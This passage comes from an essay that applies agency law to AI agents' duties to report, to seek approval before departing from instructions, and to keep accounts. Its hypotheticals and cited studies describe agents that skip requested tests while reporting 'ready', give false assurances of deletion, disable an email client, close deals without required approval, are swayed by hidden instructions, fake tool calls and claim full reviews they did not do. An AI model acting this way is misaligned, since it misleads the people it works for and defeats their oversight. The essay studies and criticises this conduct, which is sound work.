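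An AI agent's activity log comes close to satisfying § 2020, since it lists what the system did. But a log could list every step of the record-player purchase and still leave out the cheaper shop. Section 8.11 is therefore the better guide to which facts belong in a report, and Rule 1.4 is the better guide to presenting them. The rule's provision on forbidden help is also useful for AI agents, which sometimes decline part of a task. Cheong and colleagues note that under agency law, too, an agent who refuses an instruction should tell the principal. An AI agent that drops a step on safety grounds and delivers the rest without comment leaves the user believing she has everything she asked for.

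### Five questions for an AI agent's report

Suppose the secretary of a rowing club asks an AI agent to write a program that sends each member a letter thirty days before their membership expires. She tells it which library (a package of ready-made code) to use to produce the letters, and asks it to test the program on last year's membership list before finishing.

The library will not install, so the AI agent uses a different one. The trial on last year's list runs too long, so the AI agent skips it. The club's spreadsheet contains expiry dates such as 03/04/2027, which the program reads as 3 April. The AI agent then reports only that the renewal program is ready and will run every night, which is true.

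Nobody would sue the software over the letters, but § 8.11 can still serve as a specification for its report. Put in a workable order, its conditions become five questions:

1. What do the AI agent's working text and records contain, and what else would careful work have turned up?
2. Which of these facts could change what the secretary does, or are of a kind she has shown she wants to hear about?
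3. Has she asked to be spared any of them?
4. Does a stronger duty to someone else require keeping any of them private?
5. When and how must the rest reach her to be of use?

The system searches for facts before judging their importance because, if it starts by deciding what was important, it will miss whatever it never looked for. It considers the secretary's wish to hear less after that judgment, since a general request for short reports should not lead it to omit a fact she needs.

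The AI agent can easily identify the new library from its log, which records the failed installation and the one that followed. The secretary named the old library, which suggests that she cares which one the program uses, even if the letters look the same. If the new library cannot print accented characters, the change is also material because a member called Zoë will get a letter with her name wrong. The report should mention this effect, since the secretary would learn very little from "Replaced the PDF library". Whether the AI agent should have asked before making the change is a separate question about prior approval.

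The skipped trial is the most important of the three. She asked for it, and she will reasonably take "ready" to mean that the program passed. It is also harder to find than the new library, because a skipped step leaves no entry in the log, or at most a line showing that it started and stopped. To find an omission, a system has to compare the instructions with the log and look for a request with no result.

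The assumption about the date is the hardest to find, since the AI agent may never have written it down. But the program contains an instruction to read the day first, and the spreadsheet contains dates that can be read either way. Anyone who looked at both would see that someone had chosen how to read them, so the AI agent has reason to know it. An entry such as 03/25/2027 further down the column would show that the club puts the month first. A careful worker would have looked for one, so this is a fact the AI agent "should know". If the club does put the month first, the member whose membership runs out on 4 March will get the letter that same day.

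If the secretary had asked not to hear about technical details, the agent could leave out the name of the library, but it should still report the misspelt names, the missing trial and the dates, because to her these are not technical details. None of the facts is anyone else's secret. The agent should tell her before the program first runs, in the same message as the word "ready" and above it, and four plain sentences would be enough.

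### The self-knowledge objection

The discussion so far assumes that the AI agent can find out what it did, which Cheong and colleagues doubt. They think that an agent can perform the duty of disclosure only if it can examine its own workings and judge correctly how much it knows, and that AI agents cannot reliably do either.

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models could judge fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. According to Cheong and colleagues, this ability breaks down on open-ended tasks and gets worse when models put their confidence into words, and models often express high confidence in wrong answers. Models' explanations are also unreliable. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that an irrelevant detail, such as the position of the correct option in the worked examples, could sway a model's answer, and that the model would then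 give a plausible line of reasoning that never mentioned that detail.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about an AI agent's knowledge of what it has deleted. In the study, AI agents had their own email accounts, file storage and access to a chat server, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. One agent, named Ash, published a document that identified six researchers without their consent. One of the six demanded that Ash delete the names from its memory. Ash removed the names, email addresses and research descriptions from its long-term memory file and its daily logs. It refused to show him the whole file, but it offered a "diff", a line-by-line list of what it had removed, and told him that the record was gone.

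This was wrong. The names were no longer in the files, but they were still in the conversation, which the model rereads each time it replies. A second researcher caught the inconsistency when he found that Ash had acknowledged in a private chat that it knew the man who had complained. Ash then explained the difference between its stored files and the current conversation, but by then the explanation looked like an excuse.

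Cheong and colleagues say that Ash did not understand this difference and so could not accurately represent what it still "knew". Shapira and colleagues say that Ash explained the difference accurately. This partly undercuts the claim that Ash did not understand it, but a model that can explain a distinction when challenged may still fail to apply it when it writes an assurance. In another case that Shapira and colleagues describe, an AI agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its whole email client without reliably checking that the secret was gone. The researchers were looking for failures, so their cases show that false reports of this kind happen, but not how often.

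The researcher who complained was not Ash's owner. A human agent in Ash's place would have owed the duty to inform to the owner, and the law of misrepresentation would have covered the false assurance to the researcher. But an owner would certainly want to know that the software was giving false assurances on his behalf, and a system that misreports its files to a stranger can do the same to its owner.

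### What the records can supply

The best answer to the objection is the phrase "has reason to know". Cheong and colleagues, in summarising § 8.11, apply it to the principal's wishes, but in the Restatement it also applies to the agent's knowledge of the facts. It sets an objective standard based on what a reasonable person would conclude from the information the agent has, whether or not the agent has looked inward. A fact in the system's own records counts, even if the model would omit it when asked what it remembers.

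The judges in *Keppel* could establish what Atkins knew from written records, without having to examine his state of mind. His diary recorded Daniel's visit and the offer of £6,750, and a note of a telephone call showed that he had passed the offer on to Essam. The firm kept its commission because Atkins sincerely believed he owed Keppel nothing more, but that belief did not excuse his failure to tell Keppel about the offer.

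Ash's records would have supported an accurate report in the same way. The diff showed which lines the AI agent had removed from its files, and a simple search of the conversation would have found the names that remained. The agent could then have said that it had removed the names from its files but that they were still in the current conversation. In the rowing club case, the log, the program and the spreadsheet together show the library, the missing trial and the date format. A developer should therefore have the system build its report from these records rather than from the model's recollection.

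Cheong and colleagues could reply that an objective standard needs a reasonable agent to measure against. They argue that no such baseline exists for AI agents, because software has no equivalent of licensing exams, professional codes or malpractice cases. This objection is strong when judging whether an AI agent chose a sensible software library. It matters less when judging whether the agent "has reason to know" something, because the standard can be what a competent person would learn from the records, given enough time to read them.

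An objective standard lets a court blame a company that had the facts in its logs and failed to pass them on, but it does not make the reports accurate. The model must still pick the few facts that matter out of thousands of log lines, and it can pick badly. If the deployer kept no records, a claimant can rely only on "should know" and would have to show that a careful company would have kept them.

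An agent's reasons are harder to recover than its acts. A log can show that the shopping assistant bought from the $350 seller after opening the page of the $300 one. If it preferred the more expensive seller because training had taught it to value that seller's promise to help animals, the log may not record this, and the assistant's own explanation may be made up. No single purchase would give anyone reason to know of the preference, but a provider could detect it by running the same purchase several hundred times, with and without the promise. So the provider may be the party that should know of the preference, if the law or a contract requires it to run such tests. Meanwhile, the assistant can still tell the customer what she needs to know, which is that it saw the same product for $300.

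The records are also little help in judging how sure the AI agent should be or what a job will cost. Cheong and colleagues cite work by Bai and colleagues (2026), who found that runs of one model on the same coding task could differ thirtyfold in the amount of text the model processed, which determines the bill. When asked in advance, the models also underestimated how much text they would process. Logs do contain the prices of earlier runs, so an honest estimate would give the range of those prices. The AI agent could also report what it has spent so far while the user can still stop the job.

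## Asking first or reporting afterwards when departing from instructions

When the software library for the rowing club's letters failed to install, the AI agent replaced it. An honest report would tell the secretary about the replacement, but too late for her to choose it herself or first ring the volunteer who recommended the original. An agent therefore needs a way to tell which departures from instructions it should ask about beforehand. The German Civil Code has a general two-sentence rule for this, while American and English law reach similar results through several separate rules.

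### The German rule

Section 665 of the *German Civil Code* (the Federal Ministry of Justice's official English translation) covers the mandate, which is unpaid in German law. Section 675 extends the rule to people who manage another's affairs for a fee, and section 27 extends it to the boards of clubs and other associations.

Say the owner of the rented flat has told her letting manager to give all repairs to a plumber called Marek. A tap starts to drip, Marek can't come for three weeks, and the manager knows another good plumber who is free tomorrow.

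The manager must first consider whether the owner would approve of the other plumber if she knew the facts, and he may depart from her instruction only if the circumstances entitle him to assume that she would. He has to judge this by the owner's own views, adding only the facts she lacks, here that Marek is busy. If she distrusts every other plumber in town, he has to wait for Marek, however sensible the alternative looks to him.

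Even if the agent is confident that the principal would approve, he must tell her before he departs from her instruction and wait for her decision. A dripping tap can be left for a few days, so he emails her and does not call the other plumber until she answers. The section sets no deadline after which her silence counts as approval.

Asking can be useful even when the owner will almost certainly agree. The manager has only imagined what she would say if she also knew what he knows, and she may have facts that he lacks. Perhaps Marek fitted the tap last year and will repair it free under his guarantee, which the manager won't find out unless he asks.

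The manager need not ask the owner and wait for her answer if delay would be dangerous. If a pipe bursts on Saturday night, Marek does not answer his phone and water is running into the flat below, the manager may call the other plumber straight away. The exception lifts only the duty to ask and wait, so he still needs reason to think that the owner would approve, but the risk of a flood easily gives him one. The exception should last only as long as the danger, so the owner decides who repairs the tiles once the water is off. The general reporting duty in § 666 then requires the manager to report promptly to her what he did.

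### Acting without any instruction

Sometimes nobody has given an instruction. If a neighbour sees water coming under the door of the empty flat and steps in without any agreement with the owner, German law treats the neighbour as a voluntary agent. Under § 681, the neighbour must notify the owner as soon as appropriate and, unless delay is dangerous, wait for her decision.

The surrounding sections encourage rescue and discourage meddling. A neighbour who acts to ward off imminent danger is liable only for intent and gross negligence. But someone who should have realised that the owner did not want the help must pay for any damage it causes, even if they did the work carefully. If the help suits the owner's interests and her actual or presumed wishes, she must reimburse the neighbour's expenses.

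AI agents can also do work that nobody requested. While writing the rowing club's program, the AI agent might notice that twelve members appear twice in the spreadsheet and delete the second entries. The secretary gave no instruction about duplicates, so § 681 fits better than § 665. Two of the apparent duplicates may be a father and son with the same name. Leaving the second entries in the list until Monday does no harm, so the AI agent should send the secretary the names and leave the spreadsheet unchanged.

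### Obedience and interpretation at common law

The common law gives agents no general permission to depart from instructions on the ground that the principal would approve. Under § 8.09 of the American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement, an agent must act only within the scope of actual authority and comply with all lawful instructions from the principal and from anyone the principal designates.

This leaves the agent more freedom than it seems to, because actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Common law treats some of what German law calls a departure as a matter of interpretation. If the owner's notes say "Marek does the plumbing", the manager might reasonably take Marek to be just a convenient plumber and call someone else when he is busy. The manager would then be acting within his authority and need not ask first. He could not reasonably read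 the notes that way if they said "nobody but Marek".

An agent who would rather not ask will be tempted to interpret instructions broadly. Section 2319 of California's Civil Code, which Public.Law and FindLaw reproduce online, gives an agent authority to do everything "necessary or proper and usual" in the ordinary course of business for the purpose of the agency, so the manager may pay a normal call-out charge without asking. But under section 2322, even a very broad general authority does not allow an agent to define the scope of the agency, so a manager whom the owner has told to "take care of everything" cannot decide that this includes selling the flat.

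When instructions are ambiguous, the principal may be bound by the agent's reading of them. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921), a commercial case from Ceylon in the New Law Reports (NLR), the agent had understood ambiguous instructions differently from the principal, and the court held the principal to the agent's acceptance. This is fair, since the person who writes an instruction can most easily make it clear. It is less fair if the agent noticed the ambiguity and could have resolved it with a phone call. The Restatement protects only what the agent "reasonably" understood, and a guess is harder to defend as reasonable in that case.

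A clear instruction can also become outdated. Suppose the owner tells the manager to renew the tenant's lease, and the manager then discovers that the tenant has been subletting the flat to tourists. Under § 3.09, actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. The manager must therefore not sign the renewal. But the section gives him no new authority to evict the tenant or find another, so he has to stop and ask the owner, much as he would in Germany.

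### Emergencies at common law

California's section 2320 is the clearest common-law counterpart to the German exception for danger. It allows an agent to disobey instructions when this is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate. The manager with the burst pipe could rely on it as easily as on § 665.

The two rules would give different answers for a principal with unusual wishes. Imagine that the owner, after a burglary, has forbidden any workman to enter while she is away, and has said that she would rather pay for water damage. Calling a plumber might still clearly be in her financial interest, which seems to satisfy the Californian test. It would fail the German one, because the manager knows that she would not approve. The German test is the better one here, since she is the one who pays for the damage and she has already thought about it. (The neighbour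 below, who has not agreed to anything, may have a claim of his own.)

In the English case *China Pacific S.A. v. Food Corporation of India (The Winson)* (1981), reported in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, a ship carrying wheat to Bombay ran onto a reef in the South China Sea in January 1975. Salvors took 15,429 tons of the wheat to Manila and stored it at their own expense. The House of Lords held that the owners of the wheat had to reimburse them. The case concerned bailment, the law on holding other people's goods, so it is good authority for paying someone who preserves your property but weaker authority for letting an agent override your orders.

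### A decision table

The German and common-law rules depend on largely the same three variables. The table below follows § 665 where the rules differ. "In time" means before the harm happens, so an owner who answers her phone during a flood counts as reachable.

| Would the principal approve? | Can the agent get an answer in time? | What does waiting cost? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
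| Probably | Yes | Little or much | Ask, and wait for the answer |
| Probably | No | Little | Leave a question and do not depart from the instructions |
| Probably | No | Serious harm | Do what prevents the harm and report at once |
| Doubtful | Yes | Little or much | Follow the instructions, or ask |
| Doubtful | No | Little | Follow the instructions and leave a question |
| Doubtful | No | Serious harm | Follow the instructions and report the danger at once |

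The missing library belongs in the first row. The secretary would probably approve a substitute, because she cares more about the letters than the software. But she is answering messages this afternoon and the first letters are not due for three weeks, so the AI agent should ask and wait. Meanwhile, it can write the part that reads the spreadsheet and prepare a sample letter with the new library. Its question should include what she needs to know to decide: the library she named will not install, another one works but misprints the name Zoë, and she can accept the misprint or have the AI agent keep trying with the first.

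Two months later the program is in use, and the secretary has told the AI agent to keep it running every night while she is on holiday. At two one morning, a fault makes the program send the renewal letter to every member, including those who have just paid. Sixty letters have gone and 340 are waiting. The secretary is asleep and does not answer. She would obviously want the letters stopped, and nobody can recall a sent letter. This case falls in the third row, so the AI agent should pause the queue against her instruction and message her at once.

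The pause is enough to prevent the harm. An apology to the sixty members can wait until morning, and the secretary may want to word it herself. In its message, the AI agent should tell her that it has stopped the program despite her instruction, that sixty members received the wrong letter, and that the other 340 letters are still in the queue. It should also ask what she wants done about the sixty.

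### When asking is cheap and nobody answers

An AI agent can send a question in a second at almost no cost, but answering it takes the secretary's attention, which she delegated the job to save. If she gets thirty requests in an hour, she will probably start approving them unread. She is then responsible for decisions she has not made, and she approves the one important request as quickly as the others. Applied literally, § 665 would require many of these requests, because it has no exception for trivial departures.

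It is better for the principal to specify in advance which decisions the agent must ask about, so that the agent need not guess what the principal would approve. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of Ethan, a fictional patient who sends an AI agent to negotiate down a $5,450 hospital bill. The agent may settle at $2,650 or less without asking, must ask him before agreeing to a price between $2,650 and $3,600, and must never agree to more than $3,600. It must also ask before sharing his pay stubs.

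This works well for prices, which Ethan can rank before the negotiation starts. It would not have helped the secretary, who could hardly have listed every library that might fail to install. She could still give a general instruction, such as "ask before changing anything members will see." The bands must come from the user or someone acting for the user. An AI agent that widened its own middle band because Ethan was slow to reply would be defining the scope of its own agency, which section 2322 forbids human agents to do.

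The opposite problem arises when an AI agent works overnight. If the library fails at eleven and the secretary wakes at seven, waiting for an answer takes eight hours. A lost night is a nuisance, but hardly a "danger" in the sense of § 665. The deployer can reduce the lost time by having the AI agent check for likely obstacles before the user leaves, and by letting it continue with whatever does not depend on the answer.

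An AI agent could also give notice with a deadline, saying that it will use the other library at six in the morning unless the secretary objects. California law has a similar rule for factors, merchants who sell goods for someone else and have often lent the owner money against those goods. Under section 2027, a factor whose principal forbids a sale at the market price may still sell to recover that money, after giving reasonable notice of the intention to sell and the time and place. But that rule protects the factor's own money, and an AI agent has no such claim. A deadline is therefore acceptable only if the user has agreed in advance that silence will count as consent.

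Neither § 665 nor section 2320 mentions whether the principal can undo the departure, which matters more for software than for plumbing. If the AI agent tries the new library in a separate copy of the program, the secretary can reject it the next morning and lose nothing. Reporting afterwards then leaves her with almost as much control as asking first, so a sensible specification would allow it. Payments, sent letters and deletions without a backup should stay under the stricter rule.

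### How often AI agents skip the question

Liu's article mainly reports an experiment on whether AI agents respect limits like Ethan's. The test has 1,764 negotiation scenarios, which combine 252 situations, including refunds, rents, salaries and second-hand sales, with seven tactics used by the other side. Each AI agent has at most ten turns, and on any turn it can privately question a simulated principal, who grants or refuses approval by fixed rules. In 30 per cent of the situations, the principal also tightens the limit partway through.

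Liu reports results for 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on 1,435 of the scenarios. Depending on the model, the AI agents closed a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23 per cent of episodes. The percentages cover all episodes, including those that needed no approval, so a model that seldom reaches a deal has fewer chances to skip a required approval. Granite-4.2-30B's 2 per cent is impressive because it reached a deal in 70 per cent of its episodes.

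Liu tested none of the leading commercial systems and no model above 120 billion parameters, and ran the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low. The rates are therefore a poor guide to what the best products would do, but they show that writing "ask me first" into the instructions does not ensure that a model asks. A simple rule-based program that Liu wrote for comparison never skipped a required approval, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

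The AI agents also missed some changes to their instructions. Of the deals they made after the principal tightened the limit, 13 per cent met only the old limit. A human agent who did this would plainly breach § 8.09.

One of the seven tactics was false urgency, in which the other side claims that its offer is about to expire when it will in fact improve. Any exception for emergencies invites this trick, since a seller who can create a sense of danger can get the agent to act without asking first. False urgency raised the rate of breaches by only one percentage point, which could be chance. But the principals in the test had given no permission to act alone in an emergency, and an AI agent with that permission might be easier to rush. Instructions hidden in the other side's messages raised the rate by 16 points.

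Liu tried to improve one model, Qwen3.5-9B, which skipped a required approval in 12 per cent of episodes. A checklist of an agent's duties, which the model had to complete before each action, lowered this to 8 per cent. A longer set of loyalty instructions from another benchmark lowered it to 3 per cent, but the model then reached less than half as many deals. A guard in ordinary program code, which controlled the binding steps, lowered it to 2 per cent.

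None of these measures much improved Liu's main score, the rate of faithful success. An episode counts as a faithful success only if it ends in the right outcome without any breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The model scored 30 per cent without help, 30 with the checklist, 23 with the loyalty instructions and 33 with the guard, and the gain from the guard could be chance. The guard did not read the model's messages, so the model kept revealing private facts and its principal's limit to the other side. The guard did enforce approvals well, at least on this one model. A deployer who wants an AI agent to ask before it pays should put the requirement in code as well as in the prompt.

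The test cannot show whether AI agents ask too often. A question takes only one turn, the simulated principal always answers and shows no fatigue, and Liu does not count needless questions.

A question is also useful only if it describes the choice correctly. Liu counted how often an AI agent asked its principal to approve an amount that the other side had not offered. This happened in 27 per cent of episodes with gpt-oss-20b, which also had unusual trouble with the required format, and in at most 7 per cent with every other model. Some of these requests may have been harmless, because the count includes requests to approve the AI agent's own counter-offer. But if the hospital has offered $3,200 and the AI agent asks Ethan to approve $2,900, his approval does not cover the hospital's offer. The deployer can prevent this by having the program copy the current offer from the log into every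 request, so that Ethan sees the right figure whatever the model writes.

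## Keeping records and rendering an account

When Ethan approves a payment of $3,200 for his hospital bill, he settles what the AI agent may spend. The duty to account covers what he will still want to see afterwards: that the hospital received $3,200, that he owes nothing more, and that the agent no longer has his card number.

### What the law requires

Under § 8.12 of the 2006 Restatement, an agent who handles the principal's property must not deal with it in a way that makes it look like the agent's own, must not mix it with anyone else's, and must keep and render accounts of what comes in and goes out on the principal's behalf. The agent and principal can agree otherwise.

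The ban on mixing the principal's property with the agent's own makes the accounts possible. If the letting manager pays the rent from the flat into his own bank account, his bank statement lists the owner's plumbing bills among his own groceries, and only the manager can tell which is which. In *Yates et al. v. Arden et al* (1838), the District of Columbia Circuit Court held that an agent who mixes his employer's goods with his own must tell them apart, or the whole counts as the employer's. In 1937, the Nebraska Supreme Court quoted a similar ban from the first Restatement and added that an agent who admits receiving the principal's money must show that he disposed of it properly.

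According to a comment in the Restatement of 1958, quoted in *Walker Land and Cattle Co. v. Daub* (Justia), an agent ordinarily has to record the people involved, the dates and amounts of what came in, and the payments made. The agent must also take the receipts that businesses customarily give. The standard depends on local custom and the nature of the job, so the manager needs an invoice from the plumber but probably not a receipt from a parking meter.

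Under section 666 of the German Civil Code, in LawEuro's *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, the agent must make the necessary reports during the job, answer questions about its state on demand, and render an account once it is done. Section 667 requires the agent to hand over everything received for the job or obtained by doing it. The letting manager must therefore hand over the leftover rent, the spare keys and the guarantee for the new boiler. If he has spent any of the owner's money on himself, he owes interest on it under section 668.

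American statutes on powers of attorney add deadlines. Under the Maine Legislature's *Agent's duties*, an agent must keep a record of all receipts, disbursements and transactions, but need not show it to anyone until a court orders it or an entitled person asks. The agent then has 30 days to comply or to explain in writing why they need more time, which gives them another 30 days. The principal can ask, as can a guardian or a government agency responsible for the principal's welfare, so someone can request the record even if dementia prevents the principal from doing so. After the principal dies, the person who administers the estate can ask.

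In Maine, the power of attorney can excuse the agent from keeping records. The Florida Senate's *Agent's duties* (2025) allows no such exception, though it gives the agent 60 days to answer a request, with a possible 60 more. Florida's record-keeping rule is the better model for AI agents because software can write its log as it works, whereas a niece who pays her uncle's bills may find bookkeeping a burden that he may want to spare her. Florida's deadlines are too long for software, though, because a deployer that has kept the log should be able to export it the same day. The main argument against keeping everything is privacy, since the log of an AI agent that reads someone's email will contain other people's messages. A deployer can deal with this by limiting who may open the log and how long it is kept.

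### What an account looks like

An account has four parts: what came in, what went out, the proof of each item, and the balance for the principal. Section 259 of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, requires a "structured compilation" of income and expenses, with receipts where these are customary. A complete but unsorted set of invoices would therefore not be enough.

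English courts want trustees to give an explanation as well as figures. *Trustee's duty to account*, a page by the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, quotes a judge who required a narrative of the trustee's dealings with the assets. Another judge thought that the standard of record-keeping depends on the circumstances, and expected very clear and detailed records from a paid trustee. According to New Square Chambers (2025), a trustee's explanation must let the beneficiary understand the position well enough to object if there is reason to. These are trust cases, but the test is useful for anyone who has to account for another person's money, and a 40,000-line log with no summary would fail it.

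Suppose the owner of the café gives her manager $10,000 to fit out a second room. A month later the manager hands back $1,400 with her account. She has spent $6,200 on a coffee machine, for which she has the invoice and a bank record, and $1,500 on furniture, for which she has a receipt. She paid the remaining $900 in cash to movers, but she has no receipt and cannot remember the firm's name.

The figures add up, but that proves very little, because a manager who had pocketed $900 would also have made them add up. The owner also complains about two chairs that arrived broken. The shop offered a $250 refund to anyone who applied within two weeks, and the manager never applied.

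The English High Court explained the traditional names for the two objections in *Ultraframe (UK) Ltd v Fielding and others* (2005). The owner "falsifies" the account when she challenges a payment that the manager should not have made or cannot justify. If she succeeds, the court treats the money as unspent. She "surcharges" the account when she argues that the manager would have obtained more with proper care. If she proves it, the court treats the missing sum as received.

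| | Manager's account | After both objections |
|---|---|---|
| Received from the owner | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Refund on the chairs | $0 | $250 |
| Coffee machine | −$6,200 | −$6,200 |
| Furniture | −$1,500 | −$1,500 |
| Movers | −$900 | $0 |
| **Balance due to the owner** | **$1,400** | **$2,550** |

On the corrected account the manager owes $2,550. She has already handed over $1,400, so she still has to find $1,150.

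### Who has to prove what

The owner only has to object to the $900, and the manager must then prove that she made the payment and that it was for the café. But for the $250 refund, the owner has to show that the manager was careless.

English courts handle the two objections in different kinds of account. An account in "common form" covers only what the trustee actually received and what happened to it, and the beneficiary need not accuse the trustee of anything. Complaints about money that the trustee should have collected belong in an account on the footing of "wilful default", which covers any failure to do what a prudent trustee would have done, even if the failure was not wilful (1EC, 2024). In WTLR's *Henchley & ors v Thompson & anr* (2024), the court had ordered an account in common form, so the beneficiaries could not use it to complain of neglect. A café owner in their position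 would get her $900 but would have to ask for the wider account to pursue the $250.

If the manager had collected the refund and left it out of her account, the common form would be enough, because she would have received the money, but the principal would have difficulty discovering the omission. Solicitors Journal's *Ross v Phillips* concerns a trustee who failed to disclose rental income from properties in the English town of Chatham. The order in that case, which appears in the High Court's *Helen Ross on behalf of HRP Complete Solutions LLP v Andrew John* (2026), required the defendants to verify their account in a witness statement and attach all the relevant documents. The claimants then had about five weeks to object in writing, and could use evidence from estate agents, who know what such properties usually earn. A principal who suspects that an account omits money the agent received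 generally needs outside evidence of this kind, because the agent's own records omit it too.

A court will not guess where proof is missing. New Square Chambers report that in *Hubbard v Hubbard* (2025) the judge accepted that he could allow a trustee less than the sum claimed, but only if some evidence supported the lesser sum. He could not rely on his own knowledge of what things cost. The café's manager therefore cannot ask the judge to assume that moving a coffee machine costs a few hundred dollars. She could bring a record of the cash withdrawal, or a quote from a similar firm. The rules on who bears the loss cover agents who have kept no records at all.

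The High Court case *Vanida Walker v Ekkachai Somboonsarn* (2025), a family dispute over London restaurants, shows how a very large account can fail. A son had to account to his mother for two properties he held on trust for her. His wife compiled more than 5,000 pages, which he verified in a one-page statement. The mother's side listed the disputed items in a Scott schedule, a table with a row for each item.

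One property was a small terraced house that three restaurants had used as a kitchen and store. The son claimed about £134,000 of disputed expenses on it, half of it for light and heat. The court struck out the whole sum because he had not shown that these were the owner's expenses. If he had paid bills that the restaurant companies should have paid, he had to take that up with the companies. For the same reason, the court removed from the receipts a £10,000 Covid grant and a small refund for waste collection, which helped him a little.

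He also wanted credit for £259,643 that he said he had put towards buying the other property. The claim failed mainly because he should have raised it at the earlier trial, but the court also found his evidence unconvincing. His bank statements showed large payments out, but also closely matching sums coming in from sources he could not show to be his own, so they did not prove whose money it was.

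### The sworn statement of completeness

An invoice can prove that the manager bought a coffee machine, but no document can prove that she received nothing beyond what she reported. Under § 259 of the German Civil Code, the principal may demand a formal declaration that the agent has stated the income as completely as possible, if there is reason to think the agent prepared the information on income without due care. The declaration covers only income, which makes sense because the agent already has to support expenses with receipts.

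Section 260 similarly requires someone who must hand over a collection of objects, such as the contents of a house, to provide a list. They may also have to declare that the list is complete to the best of their knowledge. In either case, the principal can require a declaration only if they have reason for suspicion and the matter is not minor. The principal must pay the costs of taking the declaration.

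The declaration stands "in lieu of an oath". According to German Probate Lawyer's *Affirmation in lieu of an oath (eidesstattliche Versicherung)*, a person who makes a false declaration before a competent authority risks up to three years in prison or a fine. That risk may well lead an agent who has left out a rebate from the furniture shop to disclose it.

A signed declaration that an account is complete does not carry over to AI agents. An agent can produce the sentence "this list is complete" as easily as any other, and it risks nothing if the sentence is false. A manager at the deployer could sign instead, but would know only what the logs contain. It is better to have a separate program compare the agent's list with the records of the bank or the storage system and report any item that appears in only one of them. Someone at the company can then make a narrower declaration that logging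 was switched on for the whole job and that nobody has edited the resulting log.

### What an AI agent holds and how it can prove what it did

Cheong and colleagues mention that the duty to account also applies to AI agents but do not analyse it at length. It deserves more attention because an AI agent usually needs access to property to do anything useful. Suppose the café's manager puts an AI agent in charge of fitting out a third room. She gives it a payment card with a limit, the password for the café's supplier account, and a folder of plans and invoices that happens to include the staff's bank details. It also has an allowance of computing time, which the café pays for. In law the software holds none of these, and the companies that run it have the café's data and money in their systems, but the account rendered to the café has to cover all four.

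The card is the easiest to account for, since it works like the $10,000. The password needs an inventory of the kind in § 260. In Florida, an agent who may open the principal's safe-deposit box must make an accurate inventory at every visit. An AI agent that logs in to the supplier's account could similarly record what it found there and what it changed. For the files, the owner needs to know which copies exist and who has received one. Software can't give back a password the way a manager gives back a key, so the owner has to change it. The final report should remind her to do so and list any copies of the files that the AI agent could not delete.

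The ban on mixing a principal's property with anyone else's is also important. If a provider runs the purchases of a hundred customers through one supplier account, it may be unable to tell which customer a refund belongs to. Separate accounts, or at least a customer number on every entry, would avoid this.

An AI agent's final message proves about as much as the manager's word about the movers. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, including software code and mathematical proofs, and asked them to state how they had scoped the review. They checked these statements against the record of each agent's tool calls. The test was lenient, since a file counted as covered if a single line unique to it appeared in the record. The agents still left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per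 cent of 1,140 runs. In just over half of these incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5 per cent they did not mention the gap.

Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the file sets large and awkward, so the rates would be lower on easier jobs. But every set was small enough for each model to take in at once, so the work was feasible. The false claims also concealed missed faults. AI agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of the faults that the researchers had planted, compared with 32 per cent for those that had touched every file.

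The record of tool calls is much better evidence than the AI agent's message, provided the agent cannot alter the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigation was by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls. The deployer should therefore have separate software write the log and prefer documents from the other side of a transaction, such as the bank's statement or the supplier's invoice.

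Even a perfect log, like the bank statements in the restaurant case, can prove that $900 left the card but not that the café needed what it bought. Each payment should therefore be linked to the instruction it served. A log also won't show the $250 refund that nobody claimed, because it records only what happened. An owner can use the log to falsify an account by challenging a recorded payment, but to surcharge it for money the agent should have obtained, she needs to know what a careful buyer would have done.

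### Who answers for subagents

Agents often delegate part of their work. Suppose the café's manager, with the owner's permission, sends a friend to buy the furniture, and the friend loses the receipt. Under § 3.15 of the American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, so the manager is responsible to the owner for the lost receipt.

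Other rules are more lenient. In Maine, an agent under a power of attorney who delegates is not liable for the other person's mistakes if the agent took care in choosing and monitoring that person. Under § 664 of the German Civil Code, her liability depends on how much she handed over. If she was allowed to transfer the whole job to the friend, she is liable only for fault in making the transfer. If the friend merely helped her, she is liable for the friend's fault as if it were her own.

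Many AI agents also split up their work by starting other agents that each do a part and report back. Engineers call these subagents too. The result of section 3.15 is still right here, although the section does not literally apply to software. The café dealt with one company, saw one report, and had no say in how many processes the software used. Maine's defence makes sense for a niece who hires a roofer she cannot supervise, but a company whose software starts its own subagents can record everything they do. The defence is more plausible if the company hires another company's AI agent, but the hiring company would still have to monitor the work.

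There is published evidence that this monitoring is weak. Developers release their models with system cards, which describe the tests they ran and the faults they found. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". This is like a human agent telling the principal that the furniture has been paid for because a friend said so, without checking the receipt.

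Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and either required the AI agents to use subagents or forbade it. More of the reviews covered every file when the agents used subagents. But when a review was still incomplete, Anthropic's models concealed the gap more often with subagents than without them, and OpenAI's models concealed it nearly every time in both conditions. The comparison is not quite even, because the reviews that stayed incomplete despite the subagents may have been the hardest ones. Still, it shows that using subagents does not by itself make a report more honest.

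The principal may also have trouble getting the subagents' records. The products in the study stored these records in different ways, and the researchers had to collect them and add them to the main transcript before they could measure anything. A deployer should do the same for its customers. The account should then distinguish what the main AI agent checked itself from what it is repeating from a subagent.

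### Reporting what the work cost

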